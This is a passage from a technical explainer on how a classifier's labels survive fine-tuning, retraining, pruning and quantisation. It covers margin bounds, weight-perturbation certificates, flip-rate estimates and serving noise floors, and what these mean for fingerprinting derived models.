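# How a classifier's labels survive fine-tuning, retraining and compression, and what that means for detecting derived models

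## Labels, margins and what counts as a derived model

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "horse". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answers using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training runs labelled examples through the network and adjusts the weights until most of the answers are right.

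Training a model costs much more than copying one. Anyone who gets hold of the weights, lawfully or not, can adjust them, shrink the network and offer the result as a new product. Outsiders then see only a service that takes inputs and returns answers. The owner of the original may want to enforce a licence, and an organisation that finds a security flaw in one model may want to know which of its other models carry the same flaw. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) lists this second use alongside the protection of intellectual property. Both uses require telling a modified copy from a separately trained model. One family of methods does this by comparing the classes that the two models assign to the same inputs.

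### One input, three scores

Suppose a three-class network is given a photograph and its last layer produces raw scores, called logits, of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for horse. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities (here about 80, 18 and 2 per cent) without changing their order. The label is the class with the highest logit, here cat. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest, here 4.0 − 2.5 = 1.5.

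If we gradually alter the photograph until cat and dog both score 3.2, with horse still well below, the margin falls to zero. The input is then on the decision boundary, the set of inputs on which two classes tie for the highest logit. A further slight change can make the label either cat or dog, depending on its direction.

The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes its label. It is measured in pixel values at the network's input, while the logit margin is measured in score points at its output. The relationship between the two depends on how steeply the scores change as the input changes. If the gap between the cat and dog scores closes at 3 points per unit of input change, a margin of 1.5 reaches zero after half a unit. If the gap closes at 0.5 points per unit, the same margin reaches zero after 3 units.

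In the last layer the conversion is exact. That layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, the values that the earlier layers extract from the image. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, give the distance in feature space from an input with label i to the tie with class j as

(logit of i − logit of j) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where wᵢ and wⱼ are the last layer's weights for the two classes. No such formula reaches back to the pixels, because the steepness varies from place to place, and for deep networks the exact boundary distance is intractable. A search for a small label-changing perturbation gives an upper bound. A cap on the steepness gives a lower one: if the margin can fall by at most L per unit of change, the distance is at least the margin divided by L. Neither bound settles the order of two inputs, and the one with the larger margin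 can lie nearer the boundary.

In practice, margin and distance to the boundary often rank inputs similarly. Ngnawé and colleagues estimated both for networks trained to resist small perturbations, using the test images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Margin and distance correlated strongly in most of these networks, up to 0.86, but more weakly in two. The result does not carry over to networks without such resistance, where practically every input lies close to the boundary.

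The original papers also differ in what they mean by "margin". *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) uses "margin" alone for the boundary distance. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compute the logit margin from the correct class instead of the top-scoring class, so their margin is negative when the network misclassifies an input.

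### What each modification does to the weights

Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights, on all layers or only the last, and usually does not move the weights far. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that networks fine-tuned from the same starting weights end up closer together and make more similar mistakes than networks trained from random weights. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) could link the language model Llemma to its parent, Llama 2, by comparing weights, even after further training equal to 37.5 per cent of Llama 2's training budget.

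Partial retraining resets the last layer to random values and then trains either that layer alone or the whole network. The other layers start from their old values, so the network keeps its learned features and only has to relearn how to turn them into class scores.

Retraining from scratch starts from new random weights. Even with the same data, architecture and final accuracy, the trained weights will differ from the original ones, because the training objective has many local minima and the starting point affects which one training reaches.

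Pruning deletes weights. *Compression Aware Certified Training* (2025) distinguishes unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights, from structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or filters (small grids of weights that the network slides across the image). Pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, but the network is often fine-tuned afterward to recover lost accuracy, which changes them.

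Quantisation uses fewer bits to store or compute a model's weights and its intermediate values, called activations. It typically replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers, rounding each weight to a nearby permitted value. Some developers simulate this rounding during training. That shifts the weights further, but it can lose much less accuracy than rounding a finished model, according to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026).

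Distillation trains a new network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student can have a different architecture and need not contain any of the teacher's weights, but it still learns behaviour from the teacher, often including much of the teacher's decision boundary.

### Derived, distilled and independent

The target model is the owner's classifier, and the suspect model is the classifier under test. A derived model is one made by modifying the target's weights, such as a fine-tuned, partially retrained, pruned or quantised copy. An independent model is one trained without access to the target's weights or outputs. A distilled model fits neither definition, and researchers disagree on how to classify it.

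Zhu and colleagues class distilled models as independent because they treat only the random starting weights as evidence that models are related, while Yang and colleagues class them as pirated. Licences also differ. One text in ScanCode LicenseDB, a catalogue of software licences, defines "Derivatives of the Model" broadly enough to include distillation. In *Output derivatives clause*, a message to an open-source licence-review list, Duan (2026) proposes separate terms for directly modified models and for "Extracted Models" distilled from outputs. Nikolić and colleagues even mention prompt engineering, which changes no weights, as a way to derive one product from another. A detection rate for "stolen" models is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of these the researchers included.

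Papers use "retraining" for several different procedures. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) lists "Re-Train Last Layers" and "Re-Train All Layers" as types of fine-tuning, and in both only the output layer gets new random weights. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021), which identifies copied classifiers from their labels near the decision boundary, uses the word the same way. In *TATTOOED* (2022), "re-train all layers" means fine-tuning on a dataset as large as the original training set. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019), retraining can mean training a new network on labels assigned by the target model, which is distillation.

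Whether a classifier's labels survive "retraining" depends on whether the word means partially retraining a copy of the target or training a new network from scratch. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Cao and colleagues, both partially retrained copies gave the target's label on all 100 chosen inputs. Fifty networks of the same architecture, trained from new random weights, gave the target's label on at most 9 per cent of those inputs. Someone who takes "robust to retraining" to mean training from scratch will therefore believe the opposite of what the experiment found.

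### The detection problem

The owner has full access to the target but can only query the suspect. The owner first chooses a set of probe inputs and records the target's label for each. Researchers call the probes and their labels a fingerprint. The owner then submits the probes to the suspect. If the suspect gives the target's label on m of n probes, the matching rate is m/n, and a rate at or above some threshold counts as evidence that the suspect is a derived model.

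Services differ in how much they return. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) lists the possibilities, from a single label, through the few most likely labels, to full probabilities, logits and even gradients. The label-only case is the hardest for the owner, who can't tell from a label whether the suspect model's margin was 5 or 0.01.

Godinot and colleagues also formally define the task as a test that takes two models and must output "copied" with probability above two thirds if they are the same, and "not copied" with probability above two thirds if they differ. Taken literally, this definition would class a fine-tuned copy as "not copied", because it is not identical to its parent. A useful test has to recognize modified copies while still rejecting a separately trained model that performs well on the same task.

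Ordinary inputs are poorly suited to such a test because accurate classifiers agree on most of them, whether or not one is derived from the other. Two classifiers that are each right on 91 per cent of inputs, roughly the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 networks above, must agree on at least 82 per cent. The flip rate is the share of inputs whose label differs between a model and a modified copy of it, and churn is the share on which two separately trained models differ. Detection depends on finding inputs with a low flip rate and high churn.

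The same logic applies to a language model if we treat its most likely next token (a word or piece of a word) as the label. Nikolić and colleagues send random prompts to a suspect model and its supposed parent and count how often their next tokens agree. They then measure how often unrelated control models agree with the suspect, and test whether the supposed parent agrees significantly more often. They use this comparison rather than a fixed threshold because agreement on 10 or 20 per cent of prompts could result from descent or coincidence.

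### Robustness and uniqueness

A fingerprint is robust if derived models still match it and unique if independent models do not. Yang and colleagues state these requirements for a single probe x, which the target labels y. Robustness requires that P′(x) = y for every model P′ derived from the target, including distilled models. Uniqueness requires that I(x) ≠ y for every independent model I. Both sets of models are infinite, so experimenters test a sample of each. Cao and colleagues used 15 derived and 80 independent classifiers for CIFAR-10. They measured robustness as the share of derived models that passed the threshold and uniqueness as the share of independent models that did not.

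Many papers summarize the outcome with the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived model scores higher on the test than a randomly chosen independent one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Cao and colleagues point out that the AUC is 1 whenever every derived model scores higher than every independent one, however small the gap, and a small gap may not hold for models outside the sample.

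The trade-off between the two requirements depends on where the probes lie. If the cat photograph is altered until it just crosses the target's boundary, with dog scoring 3.1 and cat 3.0, the target labels it dog. An independent network has its boundary somewhere else and will probably still label it cat, since the picture has barely changed, which helps uniqueness. But the target's margin is only 0.1, so if fine-tuning raises the cat logit by 0.2, the derived copy also labels it cat and the owner loses a match that should have counted.

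If the input moves further into the dog region, until dog scores 5.0 and cat 2.0, the same fine-tuning no longer changes its label. But independent networks also become more likely to label it dog. In the extreme case, a plain photograph of a dog, every competent network gives the correct label, so the label is no evidence of a model's origin. Cao and colleagues therefore avoid both extremes. Geng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IrisFP*, criticise earlier methods for placing probes deep inside a class, where they gain robustness but lose uniqueness.

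The conflict is real but slightly less rigid than it sounds, because margin and distance to the boundary differ. A modification shifts logits, so the margin protects a label in a derived copy. Where the scores change steeply, a probe can have a large margin and still lie close to the boundary.

Very easy probes can also be abused. In *FIT-Print*, Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) acted as a dishonest developer, altering images so that networks would classify them correctly with unusually high confidence. They tested the images on ModelDiff, a detection method that compares distances between outputs instead of counting labels. On a dog-breed dataset, the measured distance between the source model and independent models fell from 0.131 to 0.093. Models that did reuse the source averaged 0.108, so the independent models now appeared more closely related to it.

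### How this differs from watermarking

Fingerprinting leaves the target model unchanged, while watermarking changes it during training or fine-tuning so that it carries a mark the owner can look for later. Adi and colleagues chose 100 abstract images, assigned each a random class, and trained the network on them along with the normal data. The marked CIFAR-10 network gave the assigned label on all 100 images, while an unmarked network did so on 7.

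Cao and colleagues object that a watermark inevitably reduces accuracy, and cite a drop of 0.5 per cent from embedding 20 marked inputs in a network for ImageNet, a much larger image collection. "Inevitably" looks too strong, because the network that Adi and colleagues trained from scratch with the mark scored 93.81 per cent on CIFAR-10, against 93.42 without it, although it scored slightly lower on CIFAR-100, at 73.67 against 74.01. It is harder to answer the practical objection that an owner cannot watermark a model already in use without training it again.

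The terms "fingerprinting" and "watermarking" are also used loosely. *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (2025) argues that some methods presented as fingerprinting are really watermarking because they alter the training. Researchers working on language models have largely stopped insisting on the distinction, and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately uses "model fingerprinting" for both.

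The distinction between watermarking and fingerprinting still matters for false alarms. When the owner draws each watermark label at random from ten classes, an unmarked network has a one-in-ten chance of matching it, whatever label that network gives. The probability of matching most of 100 such labels by chance is easy to compute and tiny. Godinot and colleagues note that fingerprinting has no comparable theoretical guarantee. Fingerprint labels come from the target's own behaviour, and an independent network may share them because it learned the same task from similar data. The owner can learn how often that happens only by testing independent networks.

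## Theory: when a modified model must keep a label

If we know how far a modification moved the target model's logits, we can identify inputs on which the derived model must keep the target's labels. With one more measurement, we can also estimate how many labels changed. For models trained separately, the known bounds are loose.

### The margin guarantee

The photograph in the previous section had logits of 4.0 for cat, 2.5 for dog and 0.5 for horse. Suppose that compressing the network moves each logit by at most 0.5. At worst, cat falls to 3.5 and dog rises to 3.0, so the margin shrinks from 1.5 to 0.5 and the label is still cat. In general, if no logit moves by more than e, the top logit loses at most e and each rival gains at most e, so the margin shrinks by at most 2e. Every label with a margin above 2e therefore stays the same. If the margin is exactly 2e, the top two classes can tie.

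*Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) proves this for text classifiers whose weights stay fixed while the batch size, number format or hardware changes. The proof depends only on how far the logits move, not on why, so it applies equally to fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation. The paper also gives a sharper version, which replaces 2e with the largest logit change minus the smallest. This threshold never exceeds 2e. For example, a modification that raises every logit by 3 has e = 3, but it leaves the gaps between logits unchanged, so the new threshold is zero.

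A similar rule holds for probabilities. Total variation is the amount of probability that moves between classes, which equals half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities. If cat drops from 80 to 70 per cent while dog rises from 18 to 25 and horse from 2 to 5, the total variation is 10 points. No class can gain or lose more than the total variation, so the gap between the top two classes shrinks by at most twice that amount. Kasa and colleagues state that a label can change only if the gap is at most twice the total variation. The cat photograph has a gap of 62 points, so a modification must move at least 31 points of probability to change its label.

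*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves the same inequality for language models, with the most likely next token as the label. The inequality held at all 2.76 million changed tokens in that study, and at all 375 changed labels in one experiment by Kasa and colleagues. Because the inequality is proved, these counts mainly show that the software worked.

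A label can survive a modification even when its margin is below 2e, because it flips only if another logit overtakes the top one. If the cat photograph had a margin of only 0.1, a modification with e = 0.5 might raise the cat logit and lower the dog logit by 0.5 each, which would widen the margin to 1.1. So a changed label proves that some logit moved by at least half the original margin, but logits can move by any amount without changing the label.

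The threshold also depends on how the classifier computes its scores. Some text classifiers score each class by adding up the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. If each token's contribution can move by e, a text of L tokens needs a margin above 2Le. With 200 tokens and a movement of 0.01 per token, the margin must be above 4.

### From weight changes to logit changes

An owner cannot know e in advance, because it depends on how a stranger will modify the target, and cannot measure it afterwards if the suspect model returns only labels. The owner can instead assume a limit on the weight change and calculate how far the logits can move as a result. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) did this for networks in which every weight of a layer may change by up to a fixed amount.

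Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, give a version that covers changes to all layers at once. They measure the weight change Δθ by its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Suppose the list of logits, treated as a point in space, moves by at most L for each unit of weight change. If that point moves a distance d, the gap between two logits changes by at most √2·d, which happens when one rises and the other falls by the same amount. A label can therefore change only if

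margin ≤ √2 · L · ‖Δθ‖.

This bound is exact for the last layer alone. That layer multiplies its weights by the image's features, so L is the length of the feature vector. With a margin of 1.5 and a feature vector of length 10, the label cannot change until the last layer's weights move by 1.5/(√2 · 10), about 0.106. A slightly larger change in the worst direction flips the label.

A guarantee has to cover the worst case, which grows quickly with the number of layers. Kasa and colleagues show that an error introduced in one layer can be multiplied by the maximum amplification of each later layer. Suppose each layer adds an error of 0.01 and can at most double the error it receives. After three layers the total is at most 0.07, but after twenty it could exceed 10,000. Actual errors tend to be far smaller, because layers can also shrink differences and errors can cancel.

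Evans and Tanner tested their bound by pruning a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They followed one input with a margin of 2.55.

| Weights pruned | Largest margin change the bound permits | Margin after pruning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.61 | 2.55 | kept, as guaranteed |
| 11% | 5.40 | 2.55 | kept |
| 12% | 10.76 | 2.55 | kept |
| 16% | 57.77 | 1.23 | kept |
| 17% | 72.87 | −2.83 | changed |

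The bound guarantees the label only up to 10 per cent pruning, but the label does not change until 17 per cent, when the bound is almost 29 times the original margin. The 17 per cent figure cannot be generalised to ordinary networks, because Evans and Tanner deliberately trained this one so that pruning would change certain labels. They estimated L from the slope at a single setting of the weights, but a strict guarantee needs the steepest slope anywhere between the old and new weights. The 10 per cent figure is therefore closer to a good estimate than a proven limit.

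### Certificates against weight changes

Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, obtain a guarantee without estimating L. They study watermark labels, which the owner plants during training. To check a model, they make many copies of it, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of each copy, and record the share of planted labels each copy gives. The model's score is the median share.

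This median is stable because a small change to the model's weights barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies. For any weight change with an L2 norm below r, the new median is at least the Φ(−r/σ) quantile of the original copies' scores, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 and r = 1, that is roughly the 16th percentile. So if about 84 per cent of the original's noisy copies give at least half the planted labels, the median noisy copy of any model within distance 1 will also give at least half.

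Bansal and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with noise added to the weights, and used 10,000 noisy copies to compute the certificate. For planted labels on images with superimposed text, they could certify 100 per cent of the labels up to a distance of 0.6, 93 per cent at 0.8, 51 per cent at 1.0 and 5 per cent at 1.2. On MNIST, a simpler collection of handwritten digits, the certified share was 3 per cent at 0.8. The noisy training lowered the network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.3 to 86.0 per cent.

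These distances are tiny compared with how far ordinary fine-tuning moves a network. In its first epoch (one pass through the training data), fine-tuning moved the CIFAR-10 network by 2.85 at a low learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.93 at 0.001. Bansal and colleagues estimate that an attacker leaves the certified region within 0.03 to 0.3 of an epoch. Evans and Tanner's bound is even stricter. With their L of about 564, it protects a margin of 2.55 only up to a weight change of about 0.003.

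Bansal and colleagues nevertheless call their certified distances substantial, and they are when compared with the distances at which the worst weight changes do damage. When they searched for the most damaging weight change of a given size, a distance of 1.0 cut accuracy to 67.1 per cent, and 1.8 cut it to 8.4 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Fine-tuning can move the weights much further without such damage because it moves them in far less harmful directions, whereas a certificate has to hold in every direction. For recognising derived models, though, the relevant comparison is with fine-tuning.

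The certificate also requires access to the suspect model's weights, because the test adds noise to them. It does not cover an owner who can only query the model for labels, and the two tests can give very different results. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning at the low learning rate, the median noisy copy of the CIFAR-10 network still gave every planted label, but the fine-tuned network itself, queried normally, gave 9.4 per cent of them.

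*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) later extended smoothing over weights from watermarks to fingerprints, after showing that existing methods of both kinds are less robust to worst-case weight changes than researchers had believed. For quantisation, a natural measure is the largest change to any single weight, since rounding moves each weight by at most half a step. The L2 norm can be large even when every such change is small. For example, moving each of ten million weights by 0.001 gives an L2 distance of about 3.2, beyond anything Bansal and colleagues certified. Ordinary smoothing gives no meaningful certificate for the largest-change norm in networks with many weights. *Dimension-independent Certified Neural Network Watermarks via Mollifier Smoothing* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proposes a different kind of smoothing whose certified distance does not depend on the number of weights.

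Other certificates need the cooperation of whoever modifies the model. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a region of weight space in which every setting of the weights meets a chosen requirement. A developer can then fine-tune freely and move the result back to the nearest point in the region. The paper's experiments certify average accuracy on an earlier task, which a network can maintain while many individual labels change. In principle, the requirement could instead be that the network keeps its labels on a set of probes. However, *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the same method to reinforcement learning, notes that a standard technique for computing the bounds behind these certificates gives looser results as networks get deeper, which makes the certified region smaller.

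*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an update stayed within a declared limit, such as a maximum norm, without revealing the weights. For the language model GPT-2, the proof is 1.7 MB and a verifier can check it in about 10 milliseconds. The proof limits the change in weights, not in behaviour. A proved maximum norm could serve as the ‖Δθ‖ in Evans and Tanner's inequality, but it would have to be very small to guarantee that a label stays the same. Someone who has stolen a model also has no reason to supply such a proof.

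### How many labels flip

An estimate of the average effect is often more useful than a worst-case guarantee, because ordinary compression is not designed to change the model in the worst direction. Felicio derives such an estimate from the margin density at zero, ρ(0), and the average size of the margin shift that the modification causes. The density ρ(0) is the share of inputs per unit of margin, measured very close to the decision boundary.

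Suppose a modification shifts every margin by 0.4, half of them up and half down, and that the density near zero is 0.1 per unit of margin. Out of 10,000 inputs, about 0.1 × 0.4 × 10,000 = 400 have margins below 0.4 and are close enough to flip. Half of these shift away from the boundary and keep their labels. The other 200 flip, which is 2 per cent of all inputs. If the shifts vary in size, the same calculation applies to each size, and averaging gives

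flip rate ≈ ρ(0) × (mean absolute shift) / 2.

The formula assumes that shifts toward and away from the boundary are equally common, that the size of a shift does not depend on the margin, and that shifts are small enough for the density to stay roughly constant over the distance they cover. Felicio checked the first assumption on 372 modified language models, and the median share of shifts toward the boundary was 50.4 per cent. Measured flip rates were between 0.93 and 1.09 times the formula's prediction, depending on the kind of text. The density in the example is realistic, since Felicio estimated 0.097 for the language model Gemma-3-4B. That estimate required 32-bit scores. With 16-bit scores, rounding leaves no margins just above zero, and the same calculation gave an impossible density of −0.012.

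The formula counts only flips in which the second-ranked class replaces the first. In Felicio's data, these made up a median of 87 per cent of flips under light to moderate compression. In the rest, a class ranked third or lower moved into first place.

Fine-tuning is a bigger gap. Felicio did not test it and warns against assuming that the results carry over. The symmetry assumption is an obvious weak point. If fine-tuning pushed every margin toward the boundary, as someone trying to destroy a fingerprint would aim to do, the division by two would no longer apply and the flip rate would double.

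### KL divergence and total variation

Reports on compressed models seldom include margin shifts. They usually include the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of old to new probabilities, weighted by the old ones and measured in nats. Label flips grow with the square root of KL divergence but in proportion to total variation.

KL divergence is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise, so for small changes it grows with the square of the change, while total variation and the number of flips grow in proportion to it. For example, if a two-class model gives probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent, moving its margin 0.1 toward the boundary produces a total variation of 0.024 and a KL divergence of 0.0012 nats. Moving it 0.2 doubles the total variation to 0.049 but quadruples the KL divergence to 0.0049. A method with a quarter of the KL divergence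 of another should therefore cause about half as many flips.

The size of the effect still depends on the model and the text. Across 54 combinations, Felicio found that the flip rate was between 0.13 and 0.565 times the square root of KL divergence. A reported divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore mean that between 1.3 and 5.7 per cent of tokens changed. Most of this spread comes from averaging KL divergence over tokens before taking the root. If 100 tokens each have a divergence of 0.01, the average root is 0.1. If one token has a divergence of 1 and the other 99 have none, the mean divergence is still 0.01, but the average root is 0.01. Divergence is concentrated in a few tokens in solutions to mathematics problems, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens.

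Total variation avoids the problem. Across 802 modified models, the flip rate divided by total variation had a median of 1.05 and lay between 0.89 and 1.29 in 95 per cent of cases. A simplified case with only two classes explains why the ratio is close to 1. A small margin shift changes each class's probability by the size of the shift times p(1 − p), where p is the top class's probability. If margins have constant density, integrating this change over all of them gives an average total variation of ρ(0) times the mean absolute shift, divided by two, which is also the formula for the flip rate. In real models, larger margins are rarer and the probabilities of classes outside the top two also change, but these two effects largely cancel.

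None of this makes the ratio a guarantee. The strict bound follows from the rule that a flip needs a total variation of at least half the probability gap. Choose any gap h. Inputs with smaller gaps might all flip. Among the rest, only those whose own total variation is at least h/2 can flip, and their share cannot exceed 2TV/h, where TV is the average total variation. Hence

flip rate ≤ (share of inputs with a gap below h) + 2TV/h.

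Suppose the average total variation is 0.02 and the share of inputs with a gap below h is h/2. The bound is then tightest at an h of about 0.28, where it allows up to 28 per cent of labels to flip, while the usual ratio predicts about 2 per cent. To reach the bound, a modification would have to change the model's outputs only on narrow-gap inputs. In Felicio's compressed models, the share of labels that flipped was a median of 16 per cent of the bound.

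The small-shift reasoning also fails under heavy compression. The square-root relation holds up to a divergence of about 0.25 nats, which covers most models stored with 4 to 8 bits per weight. Above that, it predicts too few flips. With 2-bit weights, the divergence reached 8 to 18 nats and almost every token changed, so the flip rate could hardly rise further. Even with 2-bit weights, the ratio of the flip rate to total variation stayed within about 25 per cent of its usual value.

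### Separately trained models

A network retrained from scratch can have very different logits from the original, so the bound on churn has to come from accuracy instead. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) shows that churn is at most the sum of the two models' error rates, because when they give an input different labels, at least one of them is wrong.

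*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how widely churn, the share of inputs on which two models disagree, can vary for given accuracies. If one classifier is 90 per cent accurate and another is 91 per cent accurate, churn can be as low as 1 per cent when the second is right wherever the first is and also corrects 1 per cent of inputs. It is 10 + 9 = 19 per cent when the two never make a mistake on the same input. Accuracy alone does not determine where in this range a pair of models falls, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues conclude that churn has to be measured separately.

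Watson-Daniels and colleagues also prove a bound for models retrained on updated data. It applies to a softened version of churn, which gives partial weight to low-confidence predictions, and limits its expected value to

β√(πn)/γ + 2ε.

Here n is the number of training examples, β is the most that any score can change when one training example is replaced, γ is a confidence threshold, and ε is how far each model's performance may fall short of its baseline's. For 50,000 examples and γ = 0.1, the first term falls below 10 per cent only if β is below about 0.000025. A network retrained from new random weights seems unlikely to meet that condition, since Bhojanapalli and colleagues found disagreement even between networks trained on identical data.

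These are upper limits on disagreement, but an owner trying to show that a fingerprint is unique needs a lower limit. The only general one is the difference between the two models' accuracies, which is zero when they are equally accurate. It becomes useful when the owner picks probes that the target gets wrong. If the target misclassifies every probe and an independent model classifies 90 per cent of them correctly, the two must disagree on at least 90 per cent. But the owner can obtain that second figure only by training or finding independent models and testing them on the probes.

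## Measurements: quantisation, pruning and the same weights served differently

An exact copy of the target can still label a few inputs differently, because a classifier's output depends on the software and hardware that run it as well as on its weights. The share of labels that change for these reasons is the noise floor. A flip rate at or below the floor is not evidence that anyone modified the model. An owner who requires a 100 per cent match will sometimes fail to recognise an unmodified copy.

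### The noise floor

Kasa and colleagues trained 180 text classifiers from random weights, using two standard network designs (BERT and GPT-2), three sizes and five datasets. They kept the 158 that clearly beat guessing, then changed one serving setting at a time while holding the weights and texts fixed. Running a network twice with the same settings gave bit-identical logits, so any difference came from the changed setting.

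One such setting is the batch size, the number of inputs that the server processes together. It affects the order in which the processor adds numbers, which can change the result because of rounding. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101.

With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors are tiny. Changing the batch size changed none of 226,104 labels and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. With bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, changing the batch size moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. Most of the labels that changed under bf16 were near-ties. Labels changed in 30.6 per cent of cases where the margin was below 0.01, and in 0.18 per cent where it was 0.25 or more.

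The top two scores can tie exactly in bf16, where neighbouring values are 0.0625 to 0.25 apart at the size of typical language-model logits. Felicio found that the top two tokens had the same score at a median of 1.16 per cent of positions. When scores tie, the label depends on how the software breaks ties.

Some forms of 8-bit quantisation make a label depend on the other inputs in the batch. The software rounds activations to a grid whose spacing it computes from the whole batch, so one request can alter the rounding of another. Kasa and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 classifiers that score the entire text under each class. Replacing the other texts in the batch changed 2.1 per cent of labels with batches of 8 and 3.6 per cent with batches of 256. Fixing the spacing in advance removed the effect. An owner who sent the same probe twice to a service that computes the spacing from each batch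 could get two different labels.

Serving the same weights differently can also leave every label unchanged. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, studied Laya, a network with 421 million parameters that reads a text, a question and several named options and gives each option a probability. They reran it at full precision with other batch sizes and with the inputs in reverse order, and none of its 2,294 decisions changed. But they used one graphics card and one software version throughout, and a model's owner cannot control the hardware or software behind someone else's service.

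*Chinese Decision* (2026) compares different software on a similar family of models. In a control with 1,200 decisions, moving the unmodified weights of the 4-billion-parameter model to another inference engine changed 0.83 per cent of its answers. Rounding the weights to 8 bits within that engine also changed 0.83 per cent. Khan and Tiwari cite a similar figure from Blagojevich and Sunderland, who found that changes of engine, restarts and batching changed up to 0.92 per cent of decisions. A flip rate below 1 per cent between two copies on different systems could therefore come entirely from the systems.

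### Why padding can flip a confident label

Padding can flip far more labels than rounding errors do. The texts in a batch need a common length, so the server fills the shorter ones with empty tokens. Suppose it pads a five-token review on the left to a length of eight. Counting from zero, the real tokens are in positions 3 to 7. If a longer text in the batch makes the server pad to twelve, they move to positions 7 to 11. GPT-2 adds a different learned set of numbers to the token at each position, so the network receives a different input for the same review.

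Kasa and colleagues found that changing the padded length flipped 20.1 per cent of their GPT-2 classifiers' labels in 176,778 comparisons. It flipped none in the BERT classifiers, where padding goes on the right and the real tokens keep their positions. Qwen3, a language model that uses only the distances between tokens, kept all 29,463 labels under left padding, so left padding alone is not the cause. When they trained and ran GPT-2 classifiers with positions counted from the first real token, no label changed in 25,986 comparisons. Restoring the old numbering in the same networks flipped 5,769 labels.

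Padding can also flip confident labels. Among labels with a margin of at least 4, changing precision or moving from GPU to CPU caused no flips in 3.65 million comparisons, while padding flipped 363 of 120,751. In both cases, the margin guarantee holds: a label with a margin above 2e cannot change. Rounding errors usually produce a small e, so only near-ties are at risk. Padding changes the input itself, so e can be large.

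Probes with wide margins protect an owner against rounding, but not against a service that alters the input before classifying it. For image classifiers, resizing or recompressing a picture before classification probably poses a risk similar to that of padding text.

### Equal accuracy can hide changed labels

Researchers long judged compressed models by their accuracy, which stays the same if as many labels change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. According to Khan and Tiwari, Hooker and colleagues showed in 2019 that compressed networks behave differently from the original on a narrow subset of examples even when overall accuracy matches.

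Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, measured the same effect in large language models answering multiple-choice and similar questions. Across six quantisation methods and seven tasks, accuracy changed by at most about 2 per cent, while up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. They counted only answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Including changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the count by roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

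The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer has only one way to become right, because wrong answers change more often. Their margins tend to be smaller. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, one 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question.

Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 four-option questions right. The compressed model gets 30 of those 600 wrong and changes 53 of the original's wrong answers. By chance, a third of those 53 would change to the correct option, but Dutta and colleagues note that the real share is usually higher because the remaining options are not equally likely. If half do, the compressed model gains about 26 right answers, and accuracy falls by only 0.4 points although 83 labels have changed.

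Models with equal flip rates can also differ in accuracy. Felicio pruned the language model Gemma-3-4B in two ways that caused the same KL divergence and nearly the same flip rate on mathematics problems. Removing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also takes activations into account, raised it by 4.8 points. The flip rate is the relevant figure for tracing a model's origin, and accuracy is a poor substitute.

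### Flip rates under quantisation

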